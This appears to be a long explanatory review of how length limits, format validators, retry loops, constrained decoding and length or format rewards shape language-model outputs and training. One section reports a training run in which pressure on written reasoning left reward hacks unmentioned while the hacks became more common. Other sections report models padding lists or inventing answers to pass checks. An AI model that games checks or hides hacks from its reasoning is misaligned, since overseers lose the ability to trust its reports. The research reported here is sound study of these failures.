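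These results support using length to choose among several answers to one question, but not setting a fixed length limit, because harder questions need longer chains. Hassid and colleagues divided the mathematics problems into thirds by each model's success rate. R1-32B's correct chains averaged 4,900 tokens on the easiest third and 14,400 on the hardest, while its incorrect chains on the easiest third averaged 13,700. A limit low enough to stop the typical wrong answer to an easy problem would therefore also stop the typical right answer to a hard one. On the hardest third of the science questions, correct chains were slightly longer than incorrect ones for three models and equally long for the fourth.

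Length limits don't transfer well between models either. On the hardest mathematics problems, R1-670B's correct chains averaged 23,000 tokens, longer than LN-Super-49B's incorrect ones, which averaged 16,800. *U-Space* (2026) pooled three models and found a similar problem. On four benchmarks, the median incorrect chain was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median correct one, but the two groups overlapped too much for length to show whether a particular chain was correct.

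In some settings, the length of an answer is an excellent signal of its quality. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.965 on one set of competition problems and between 0.838 and 0.929 for eight models on another, MATH-500. The average was almost the same for models trained to reason (0.872) as for those without such training (0.878), although the researchers had predicted a stronger link in the reasoning models. When they applied the signal to a benchmark they hadn't fitted it to, the AUROC fell in all eight models, by between 0.079 and 0.220, which was the worst transfer of any signal they measured.

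A model may write a long chain because it is struggling with the problem. Hassid and colleagues counted words such as "wait", "hmm" and "however" to measure how often models changed course. In mathematics, R1-32B's incorrect chains averaged 352 of these words and its correct chains 95. Longer chains contain more of them, but correct chains usually had fewer even at similar lengths. If a model writes more because it can't find the solution, stopping it early saves computation but doesn't make the answer right.

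### What would a minimum length do?

A minimum length removes short answers instead of long ones. In the X-ray study, deleting the shortest two-fifths of answers, those below 413 characters, would raise the share with errors from 72% to 88%, mainly by removing answers to the narrow questions. In RAGTruth, deleting the shortest fifth of Llama 2 13B's responses would raise the share of false ones from 57% to 64%. In both cases, the filter would make the collection less accurate without changing any of the remaining answers.

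Asking a model to write more can make its text less accurate. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at five lengths, with otherwise identical prompts. The share of correct facts fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. On other subjects, such as viruses, it fell only from 98.1% to 96.9%. In one 100-word biography, an Indian judge became chief justice of a state court in 2010. The 200-word version wrongly gave the year as 2009.

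The decline in accuracy is modest, and most of the extra material is true. If the number of facts grows in proportion to the number of words, a biography five times as long contains about 4.8 times as many true facts and 8.6 times as many false ones. The longer biography suits someone collecting leads to check, but not someone who will repeat the text without checking it.

The likely cause is that the model runs out of facts it knows well. GPT-4o's accuracy on a person's career stayed at about 92.5% however much text about another topic came before it, so length itself was not the problem. When each 400-word text covered only early life or only personal life, 82.5% of the facts were correct, compared with 85.4% when each text split its 400 words between the two topics. A 400-word minimum is therefore probably less harmful for a broad question than for a narrow one.

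Zhao and colleagues requested a length but did not reject answers that fell short. Enforcing a minimum could do more damage, because the model would have to continue after running out of reliable facts, or it could just add harmless padding. The results also don't apply directly to people, who can look something up when they run out of things to say.

Minimum lengths are especially risky when the right answer is an admission of ignorance. Agnimo and colleagues asked three models about things that don't exist, and counted a response as correct if it declined to accept the premise. Responses that accepted the premise tended to be longer, and token count detected them with an average AUROC of 0.70. A minimum length would therefore tend to block a correct answer such as "I don't know of any such animal" and pass a long description of the animal as if it were real.

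A minimum length is still a sensible check for empty replies and for answers that a technical fault cut off after a word or two. A threshold of a few characters catches many of these, and an operator can lower it for questions where "no" is a complete answer.

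## What does repeating a request until the output passes select for?

A developer who sets a minimum length can have the system repeat each request until an answer is long enough. If the prompt stays the same and each try is an independent draw from the model, this has the same effect as collecting many answers and deleting the ones that are too short. Retrying changes which answers reach the user, but it doesn't improve any of them.

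### Three formulas

Let p be the pass rate for one prompt. The first try always happens, and with probability 1 − p it fails and the process starts again. The expected number of tries, E, therefore satisfies:

```
E = 1 + (1 - p) × E,   so   E = 1/p
```

If one answer in four passes, the system needs four tries on average. Using the average pass rate over many prompts can greatly underestimate the number of tries. If half the prompts have a pass rate of 90% and half have 10%, the average pass rate is 50%, which would mean two tries per prompt if every prompt passed at that rate. The actual average is about 5.6, because the difficult prompts average ten tries each.

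The second formula measures how far retrying moves the model's answers from their original distribution. Failing answers drop to zero, and each passing answer becomes 1/p times as likely as before, so the passing answers keep their odds relative to one another. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities, weighted by the new ones. Here that ratio is always 1/p:

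```
KL = ln(1/p)
```

The shift is the logarithm of the expected number of tries. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same result. It also shows that blind retrying shifts the output distribution as little as possible while guaranteeing that every output passes.

For the third formula, let q be an answer's quality, for instance 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let c be 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The average quality of passing answers is the average of q × c, divided by p. Subtracting the original average gives:

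```
change in average quality = (average of q × c  -  p × average of q) / p
                          = covariance(q, c) / p
```

Retrying until an output passes changes average quality by the covariance of quality and passing, divided by the pass rate. The covariance is positive if better answers pass more often and negative if they pass less often. If passing is unrelated to quality, retrying adds cost without changing average quality.

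### A minimum length, worked through

The numbers in this example are invented. A model answers in two styles, one short and one long, and the operator requires at least 150 words. A short-style answer occasionally meets the minimum, and a long-style answer occasionally falls below it.

| Style | Share of answers | Correct | Pass the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 70% | 90% | 5% |
| Long | 30% | 75% | 90% |

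The long answers are less accurate, in line with what researchers usually find. Within each style, right and wrong answers pass equally often.

```
pass rate         = 0.70 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.90                     = 0.305
long answers      = (0.30 × 0.90) / 0.305                         = 89%
accuracy before   = 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.75                     = 85.5%
accuracy after    = (0.035 × 0.90 + 0.270 × 0.75) / 0.305         = 76.7%
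tries             = 1 / 0.305                                     = 3.3
KL divergence     = ln(3.3)                                       = 1.19
```

Dividing the covariance of −0.027 by the pass rate of 0.305 gives the drop of 8.8 percentage points. The operator pays for more than three times as many answers, and those that reach users all meet the minimum but are worse on average. If the system stops after three tries, about a third of requests end without a passing answer.

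Suppose instead that the questions need several steps of working, and only 60% of short answers are correct rather than 90%. The same rule then raises accuracy from 64.5% to 73.3%. The pass rate, number of tries and KL divergence are the same as before, so an operator can't use them to tell whether the rule helps. Someone has to grade a sample of both the rejected and the accepted answers. In the first version, 89% of the rejected answers were correct.

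Even a check that directly tests correctness becomes less reliable with more tries. Suppose a set of tests passes every correct program and 5% of wrong ones. On a task the model solves 80% of the time, 99% of passing programs are correct. On a task it solves 5% of the time, only 51% are. After three tries, nearly all tasks of the first kind have a passing program, but almost three-quarters of the second kind still don't, so later passes come increasingly from the second kind. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found this pattern with human-written tests. If wrong programs that pass cause harm, additional tries soon do more harm than good.

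### When the model sees the error message

Many libraries add the validator's error message, such as "the answer has 80 words and the minimum is 150", to the next request. This changes the distribution of the model's answers, so the three formulas no longer apply. Repeating the same request can only select among answers the model would already have given, but the error message lets the model write an answer to suit the check, for instance by adding filler or putting something in an empty field.

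Feedback can be better than blind retrying. In the invented example, suppose the model lengthens every rejected answer to 150 words and all of them pass on the second try. If the added words don't make any correct answers wrong, accuracy stays at 85.5% and the average request takes only 1.7 tries. Feedback remains more accurate than blind retrying unless the lengthening introduces errors into more than about one in seven of the correct answers that the check rejected.

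Barali and Paudel (2026), in *Padding to k*, measured what models add when a check requires more items than a document contains. They asked models to list items from real documents, such as the requests in an email, under a schema with a minimum number of entries. One email contained a single request, but the schema required three. Qwen3.5-9B filled the other two entries with an explanatory sentence and the sign-off, "Thanks, Alan".

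When a reply had fewer entries than the minimum, the researchers sent it back once with the validation error. For documents with fewer true items than the minimum, the table gives the share of replies that were padded, meaning they had more entries than the document had true items.

| Model | Padded before the error message | Padded after it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.0% | 69.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 14.0% | 78.3% |
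| Gemma 4 31B | 11.2% | 44.0% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 21.5% | 81.6% |

The experiment had no blind retries for comparison, but the message almost certainly caused the rise. The models ran at temperature 0, which removes nearly all randomness, and when the researchers sent the same prompts twice, 89% to 99% of replies were identical.

The documents in the table are an extreme case, because no complete and truthful list could pass. Minimums of two or more are also rare, appearing in 0.3% of 9,542 public schemas. A minimum of at least one appears in 7.7%, and an empty document can't satisfy that either. A second rule that looks up each entry in the source would catch only part of the padding, because about half of the extra entries in the main experiment, which had no retries, were real text from the document. Telling the models to list whatever was available if there were too few items removed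 the extra padding on average, but they also left out more true items. Barali and Paudel did not try adding that instruction to the error message.

Blind retrying can also select for invented answers. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) showed models a social media post with 12,400 likes but no reply text, and asked what the replies said. GPT-5.5 invented an answer in 2% of trials in free text and in all 40 trials when a JSON schema required one. Claude Opus 4.8 invented an answer in only about seven of 53 trials, and in 39 it broke the required format to refuse. A format validator would reject all 39 refusals and pass at most 14 replies, so blind retrying would raise the share of invented answers from 13% of all replies to at least half of those that pass. The refusals are the model's best answers here, so the covariance between quality and passing is strongly negative.

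Feedback is most useful when only the format is wrong. Amit Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, ran nine commercial models in a loop that appended the validation error and allowed three retries. None of Claude Haiku 4.5's 475 first replies passed, because the model wrapped its JSON in code fences, the marks that display text as code. At that pass rate, retrying without the error message would have been hopeless. After one error message, 240 replies passed, and 451 had passed by the end of the retries. The other 24 still failed at the end because they exceeded a length limit. The first error message had not mentioned this limit because the validator stopped checking when it found the code fences. A program that strips the fences would have made 45% of this model's wrapped replies pass without another request. The study did not check whether the contents were correct.

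Programming tasks provide the cleanest comparison of the two kinds of retry. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), Yuvraj Verma gave small code models up to eight retries on 378 tasks. The smallest (1.5 billion parameters) solved 74.9% with blind retries and 68.8% when shown its failed program and the test results. It also solved 68.8% when told only that its program was wrong, so the test results did not help. For the largest (7 billion), the two methods were statistically tied. Models shown their failed program returned a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% when they started afresh. *Failing to Explore* (2026) also found silent retries more effective on interactive search tasks, because models often repeated an invalid query after seeing the error.

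In *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026), retrying with error messages raised the final success rate of all seven models tested by 5 to 30 points, depending on the model and benchmark. The main comparison is with a single try, so it doesn't separate the value of the message from the value of another attempt. The models repaired about 77% of errors caused by an undefined name, but only about 45% of errors where the program ran but gave a wrong result. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026), extra calls helped more when each retry received new information.

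In the programming studies, the check runs the code, so padding doesn't help the model pass. A length or format check doesn't protect against padding, and an error message that names the rule also shows the model the easiest way to satisfy it.

### Forbidding invalid tokens instead

Constrained decoding blocks invalid tokens as the model writes, so it needs no retries. At each step, the software scales up the probabilities of the remaining tokens. Finished outputs always have the right form, but their distribution usually differs from the one that retrying produces.

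An invented example with two-token answers shows why. A form's country field accepts only "America" and "United Kingdom", and the customer lives in the United States. The model starts with "United" 60% of the time and "America" 40% of the time. After "United", it writes "States" 98% of the time and "Kingdom" 2% of the time. After "America", it always ends the answer, and that end counts as the second token.

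| Output | Unrestricted | Retrying | Constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (invalid) | 58.8% | 0% | 0% |
| America | 40.0% | 97.1% | 40.0% |
| United Kingdom | 1.2% | 2.9% | 60.0% |

Retrying rejects "United States" as a whole, and the model usually writes "America" on a later try. Constrained decoding allows "United" because one valid answer begins with it, then blocks "States", so the model has to write "Kingdom". The pass rate is 0.412, so retrying takes an average of 2.4 tries, and its output has a KL divergence of 0.89 from the original distribution. Constrained decoding takes one try but has a divergence of 2.35.

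*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the exact correction, which is to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the finished output will pass, and then rescale. For "United" this is 0.6 × 0.02, and for "America" 0.4 × 1, which reproduces the retrying column. Constrained decoding in effect replaces that chance with 1 whenever any valid ending exists. Real outputs have too many possible endings for software to calculate the chance exactly.

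This also qualifies the proof by Nguyen and colleagues that enforcing a format can't make a correct answer less likely if the reasoning stays the same. That holds here, since the probability of "America" stays at 40%. But only retrying is certain to divide the correct answer's probability by the pass rate, which here raises it from 40% to 97%.

Kanghee Park and colleagues analysed this distortion in a 2024 paper on what they called grammar-aligned decoding. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adapts an example from that paper, using strings of five binary digits. The grammar allows 00000 and all 16 strings that start with 1. If the model assigns every string the same probability, retrying gives 00000 a probability of 1/17. Constrained decoding gives it 1/2, because half of all outputs start with 0 and 00000 is the only string starting with 0 that the grammar allows.

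Constrained decoding can also change which allowed answer a model is most likely to give when it writes code. In *AdapTrack*, Yongmin Li, Ge Li and colleagues (2025) asked a model for a function that computes the rank of a matrix in a recent version of PyTorch, a programming library. The model's most likely answer was the old name, `matrix_rank`, which no longer exists. The correct new name, `linalg.matrix_rank`, came second at 19%, and the unrelated function `matrix_power` had only 0.2%. Constrained decoding let the model start with "matrix" and then blocked "rank", which raised `matrix_power` to 58%. Retrying until the output passed would have kept the correct name about 96 times as likely as `matrix_power`.

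### What each method costs

*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on 1,034 questions that a model had to turn into database queries. The paper's own method, CARS, records the dead ends it finds and rules them out in later tries, so its outputs follow the same distribution as those from retrying. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

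| Method | Queries with the right result | Samples per question |
|---|---|---|
| Blind retrying | 57.6% | 2.06 |
| Constrained decoding | 52.5% | 1.00 |
| CARS | 57.8% | 1.11 |

Here retrying raised accuracy by five points but took about twice the computation, and CARS kept the gain with 11% more samples than constrained decoding. Retrying becomes impractical when valid outputs are rare. In a test with XML files, it failed to produce 100 valid files in 2,000 tries, while CARS produced them in 440.

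Estimating the missing probabilities in advance takes less computation. Özgü and colleagues trained a small model to predict, from the parser's state, whether an output would end up valid. A simple version brought constrained decoding closer to the correct distribution on most of 14 grammars, with no loss of speed. But ordinary constrained decoding was closer on one of the four database queries they tested.

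None of these corrections helps when the truthful answer fails the check. Barali and Paudel's main experiment included documents with too few items to meet a minimum list length. On these, models padded 35% of lists when there was no minimum, 55% when the prompt showed one, and 90% when constrained decoding enforced it. A retry loop with a limit can end in a visible failure, whereas constrained decoding returns a padded list on the first try. Allowing "N/A" as an entry reduced padding under enforcement to 51%, though the two smallest models rarely used it.

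## What do models learn when length and format earn reward?

Retrying a request doesn't change the model, so the next request draws from the same distribution of answers. If a developer instead trains the model on the answers that pass a check, the model becomes more likely to write such answers on the first try. It also becomes more likely to reproduce any other feature those answers share.

### From selecting outputs to changing the model

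In the previous section's invented example, a minimum of 150 words raised the share of long answers from 30% to 89%. Suppose the developer trains the model on the passing answers until it imitates them exactly. Its pass rate rises from 31% to 100%, while its accuracy falls from 85.5% to 76.7%. If 60% of long answers and 10% of short ones contain a bulleted list, the training also raises the share of answers with a list from 25% to 54%, although the rule never checks for lists.

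*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) gives the general formula. A trait can be anything measurable about an answer, such as its length or whether it contains a list. Let s be an answer's score on the trait, and let ω be the factor by which a training step multiplies that answer's probability.

```
ω = probability after the step / probability before it
change in the average trait = covariance(ω, s)
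```

When a model learns to imitate passing answers exactly, ω is 1/p for those answers and 0 for the rest, where p is the pass rate. The formula then reduces to the one for blind retrying. In reinforcement learning, each step changes the model much less, but the changes add up over hundreds of steps. The biologist George Price published the same equation in 1970 to describe natural selection, in which a trait can spread because it occurs alongside a useful one.

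Soubki and colleagues tested the formula by training a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarding only correct answers. Each prompt also contained a suggested answer, which was right in 10% to 90% of cases, depending on the run. They then tested the model on 512 questions with wrong suggestions. When the training suggestions had been right 10% or 25% of the time, the wrong suggestions had almost no effect. At 50%, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in one run in three, and at 75% and 90% it did so in two runs in three each.

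This is probably because following a suggestion earns more reward only if the suggestion is right more often than a guess. In the published example, each question has four options, so a guess is right 25% of the time.

The covariance matched the measured change to within 0.016. The formula is an identity, so the two have to match if the estimates are accurate. It can't predict a training run, because computing ω requires the model from after the step. Runs with the same reward and the same quality of suggestions ended very differently, so a trait's correlation with reward doesn't determine how far it will spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a related method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

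### How much of the gain in 2023 was length?

Length was an early and well-measured case. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and developers then train the language model to score higher on that reward model. Developers had noticed that answers grew longer during this last stage. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the improvement in score came from the extra length.

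Researchers trained models based on Llama 7B on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human judgments of answers to open-ended questions, Stack uses votes on technical answers, and RLCD has conversations with machine-generated preferences.

| Dataset | Average length before and after | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate after standard training | Win rate after length-only training |
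|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 and 230 tokens | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 and 257 tokens | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 and 94 tokens | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The third column comes from sorting answers by length into groups 20 tokens wide and comparing rewards before and after training within each group. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but only by about 0.02, or 2% of that gain, among answers of similar length. This estimate is shaky because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. When a stronger penalty kept the model closer to its starting point, the lengths overlapped more and the share was 15%.

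The last column comes from an experiment that replaced the reward model with a formula:

```
reward = 1 - | length / target length - 1 |
```

An answer earns the most when its length matches the target, for example 156 tokens on WebGPT. The formula does not take the question into account, yet models trained on it beat the original model about as often as models trained on human preferences did. The judges were simulated annotators built on OpenAI models. They may favor long answers, which could inflate both win rates.

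Extra length alone doesn't explain the result, though. On WebGPT, the researchers also sampled eight answers from the original model and kept the longest. Those answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while the length-trained model's answers averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Training for length must have changed something else about the answers, perhaps making them more descriptive. If so, descriptiveness would be another trait that spread because it accompanied the rewarded one.

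Singhal and colleagues traced most of the problem to the reward models. On WebGPT, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. They then balanced the training data so that the longer answer was preferred half the time. The correlation fell to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy at predicting preferences also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, where chance is 50%. The original model had apparently learned little besides length. Another change to the reward model's training lowered the correlation to 0.35 without reducing accuracy, so some of the dependence on length was avoidable.

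### Correcting a leaderboard for length

If the judge that ranks models favors long answers, a developer can climb the ranking by making a model wordier. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) measured this effect on a popular benchmark, AlpacaEval, in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. The benchmark gives a model 805 instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. By construction, the baseline wins 50% of comparisons against itself. Its win rate fell to 22.9% when Dubois and colleagues told it to be as concise as possible, and rose to 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible.

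Their correction is a regression that predicts the judge's choice from three terms.

```
log-odds of winning = model term + length term + instruction term
length term = φ × tanh( (length - baseline length) / standard deviation )
```

The standard deviation is calculated from the length differences, and φ measures how strongly they affect the judge's verdicts on a given model. The tanh function flattens out, so an answer 2,000 words longer than the baseline's gains little more than one 1,000 words longer. After fitting the regression, the researchers set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate to estimate how the model would do if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

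With the correction, the baseline's score ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% under the same concise and detailed prompts. Models with short answers moved up the ranking. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were a little over half as long as the baseline's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. Open models trained with human feedback lost the most places, as would be expected if their developers had tuned them to this benchmark.

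The corrected ranking also agreed better with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, with the rank correlation rising from 0.94 to 0.98. This is only limited support for the correction, because the improvement falls slightly short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.07) and the voters may like long answers too. The correction also removes any advantage a model earned because its longer answers were more useful.

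Dubois and colleagues list bulleted or numbered lists among the features that influence model judges. Adding a term to the same regression can adjust for lists, bold type or emojis. The term is zero when two answers match and changes sign when they swap places. But someone has to suspect a feature before adding a term for it. The correction also applies only to the ranking, so a developer whose reward model favors long answers will still train a wordy model. These figures come from models and judges of 2023 and early 2024, so they don't show how wordy current models are.

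### Rewarding the format

A format reward gives points for an answer's structure. One of the best-known models trained with one is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), DeepSeek used rule-based rewards for accuracy and format, along with a prompt that prescribed the format. The prompt, which appears in Liu, Chen and colleagues' *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), requires the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another.

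The format reward is useful because a rule can check an answer only if it can locate the answer. A model could earn the format reward by putting nonsense between the right tags, but it would not earn the accuracy reward.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of removing the accuracy part of the reward. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, with five different rewards and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. The model scored 49.4% before this training.

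| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The original model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Chance, with a probability of 50% | 21.4 points |
| Any non-empty `\boxed{}` | 13.8 points |

Rewarding the model for putting anything in an answer box achieved almost half the gain from rewarding correct answers. This format reward was the least effective of the five rewards, behind even random ones. On the AIME 2024 competition, it added 10.3 points, while rewarding correct answers added 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model's training data, the four rewards that ignored the true answer changed scores by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, while rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage.

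Most of these gains didn't carry over to other model families. The format reward also improved general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, but the spurious rewards left the performance of OLMo models roughly unchanged and mostly failed to help Llama models, some of which got worse. Shao and colleagues reasonably warn against testing a new reward only on Qwen.

The proposed explanation is that training brought out a habit the model already had. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code while working on a problem, even though it can't run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, and those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without code. After training, even on spurious rewards, more than 90% of its answers contained code.

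As a rough check, the two accuracies average 49.4% with 65% code, which matches the model's actual starting score. If accuracy within each group stayed the same, the average would rise to 57.6% with 90% code and 60.9% with 100% code. The shift to code could therefore add at most 11.5 points, which is most of the gain from the format reward but only about half of the gain from random or wrong answers. This estimate is generous, because the model may use code mainly on problems that suit it.

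A poor starting prompt may explain much of the rest. Liu and colleagues tested the same model on the same benchmark with four prompts and no training.

| Prompt | Score on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's prompt with tags | 0.0% |
| Qwen's own mathematics prompt | 50.6% |
| Four worked examples | 61.6% |
| The question alone | 69.0% |

Shao and colleagues used Qwen's official prompt, and their format reward brought the model to about 63%. Deleting that prompt gives a higher score without any training, although the two papers' test settings may differ slightly. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) likewise raised the model from 51.0% to 75.4% by putting one worked example in the prompt. The same paper notes that the model repeats itself in up to about 20% of MATH-500 responses, compared with 2% for a small Llama model, so training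 it to finish with a boxed answer can correct more failures. But in that paper, training on one problem with a correct answer brought some improvement that a format reward did not.

In a critique of several such papers, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a training method said to improve reasoning should at least beat a few examples in the prompt, which require no training. The format reward fails that test. It probably restored ability that the official prompt had suppressed, which is useful but isn't the same as learning mathematics. DeepSeek's prompt would make the gains even more misleading, because a developer who started with it would measure every later gain from zero.

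The gains from random rewards are harder to explain, and the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) treats the question as open. One proposed explanation is clipping, a limit on how far one training step can move a probability. The later version of *Spurious Rewards* shows that this limit can amplify a model's existing habits even when the reward carries no information. Another is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a benchmark of unseen problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

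A third explanation is that clipping has too little effect to matter and that stronger models benefit more from spurious rewards. This could explain some gains outside the Qwen family. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards helped a Llama model that almost never wrote code on two kinds of logic puzzle.

### A training loss that favored long wrong answers

A model's answers can also grow longer when the reward ignores length. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training. Liu and colleagues argue that part of this growth may come from the training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), though many observers took it as a sign that the model was learning to reason more deeply.

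GRPO samples several answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. The result determines how strongly training pushes the probability of every token in that answer up or down. In simplified form:

```
push per token = (reward - group average) / (standard deviation × answer length)
```

Dividing by the answer's length causes the problem. Suppose the model gives two right answers, each with a reward of 1, and two wrong answers, each with a reward of 0. The rewards' average and standard deviation are both 0.5.

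| Answer | Push per token in GRPO | Push per token in Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 100 tokens | +0.010 | +0.5 |
| Right, 1,000 tokens | +0.001 | +0.5 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.010 | −0.5 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.001 | −0.5 |

Only the differences within a column matter, because the learning rate sets the overall scale. GRPO discourages each token of the long wrong answer a tenth as strongly as each token of the short one. Training therefore favors long answers among the wrong ones and short answers among the right ones. If every answer in the group is wrong, all the pushes are zero and the question has no effect on training.

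Liu and colleagues' fix, Dr. GRPO (for "done right"), removes the answer length and the standard deviation from the formula. Dividing by the standard deviation had given extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never solved. With the new formula, wrong answers stopped getting longer, and the model reasoned roughly as well as before with fewer tokens.

The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 27 hours on eight GPUs, and it scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, a record for a model of that size in March 2025. The score doesn't isolate the effect of the fix, because the recipe also included specific choices of model, prompt and training problems.

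Several popular open-source programs for an older algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization), had already made the same mistake. They divided by answer length, although the published formula for PPO doesn't. Liu and colleagues suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where the division is harmless because all texts fill a window of fixed length.

This bias could partly explain why wrong reasoning chains tend to be much longer than right ones. It can't be the whole explanation, because *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* found that length predicts errors about equally well in models without any reasoning training.

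### Length penalties and caps

The obvious remedy for an unwanted trait is to subtract points for it, and Soubki and colleagues suggest doing so. For length, Singhal and colleagues had already tried this in 2023, using the formula:

```
new reward = reward + (1 - length / N) × σ
```

N is the length that answers should not exceed, and σ is the typical spread of rewards in recent batches. If N is 200 tokens, a 100-token answer gains half a σ and a 300-token answer loses half a σ.

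The penalty worked on only one of the three datasets, RLCD, where it cut the average answer from 94 tokens to 72. The model trained with the penalty won 44% of comparisons against the standard version. The untrained model won 37%, so training with the penalty still helped. The judges' preference for longer answers may explain part of the penalized model's shortfall against the standard version. On WebGPT and Stack, the reward did not rise during training, and stricter versions of the penalty generally made this worse. If most of the reward comes from length, a model penalized for length has little other reward to gain.

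A length cap worked on a different dataset, WebGPT. Singhal and colleagues discarded answers above a certain length and replaced them with others from the same batch. Answers averaged 127 tokens instead of 230, and the model won 48% of comparisons with the standard version, a difference from 50% that could be due to chance. On Stack and RLCD, training with the cap failed. Because the penalty and the cap failed on different datasets, a developer has to test both on the task at hand.

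A length penalty can make giving up on hard problems the best strategy for a reasoning model. Hassid and colleagues found that R1-32B's correct chains averaged 4,900 tokens on the easiest third of mathematics problems and 14,400 on the hardest. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and each token deducts 0.00005. An attempt of 14,400 tokens loses 0.72 points, so unless it succeeds more than 72% of the time, an immediate wrong guess earns more on average. An attempt on an easy problem loses about 0.25 points and is usually worth making. Deducting points for length only from correct answers would avoid this, because a right answer would still earn more than a wrong guess as long as the deduction stayed below 1 point.

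A hard cap has a similar effect. If it cuts off a chain of reasoning before the final answer, the verifier finds no answer and gives zero reward. Training then rewards whatever reasoning fits under the cap, including guesses that happen to be right.

### Training pressure on the written reasoning

Training can also act on the reasoning a model writes before its answer. In October 2026, Google analyzed an existing training run to estimate how this affects reward hacking. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2026) quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

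| Measurement | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words associated with hacking in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The first two figures are relative changes. In a comparable run that Google examined after removing what it calls "thought visibility", the model kept mentioning hacks at about the same rate. This is good evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the drop, although the affected run was small and not part of any production model.

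The covariance formula probably explains this. If reasoning that mentions a hack gets less reward, hacks that go unmentioned get more by comparison, and training makes them more common. Penalizing the hack itself would work differently, but the grader would have to recognize the hack from the solution.

The passage Cheng quotes does not identify what applied the pressure. "Thought visibility" suggests that a grader could read the reasoning, but the grader could have been a list of phrases or another language model. The run is therefore not direct evidence about simple rules. A phrase list would be easier to satisfy, since the model could write "use the quick route" instead of "hack the test". A language model grader might catch the new wording, but if it judges only the reasoning, it can't penalize a hack that the reasoning leaves out.

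The three measurements also show how misleading it can be to monitor hacking by counting words. If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. The number that the model mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80, or 10%, while the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46. A developer who tracked only hacking-related words would have seen a 61% fall and could easily have concluded that the problem was going away.

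## What do blocklists and length rules remove from training data?

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, most of it from web pages. Developers use blocklists and length rules to decide which pages to include. They wrote most of these rules to remove junk such as menus, spam and placeholder text, but the rules also remove recipes, medical pages and an unusually large share of the text in some dialects.

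### Where the rules come from

Most open training sets start from Common Crawl, a public archive of website snapshots that goes back to 2007. Google researchers built one of the first large sets, C4 (the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus), from the April 2019 snapshot. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) lists its main rules. C4 keeps a line only if it has at least three words and ends with a punctuation mark such as a full stop. It drops any page that has fewer than five sentences, the placeholder text "lorem ipsum", or a word from a list of "bad" words. It also drops pages with a curly bracket, which usually means computer code.

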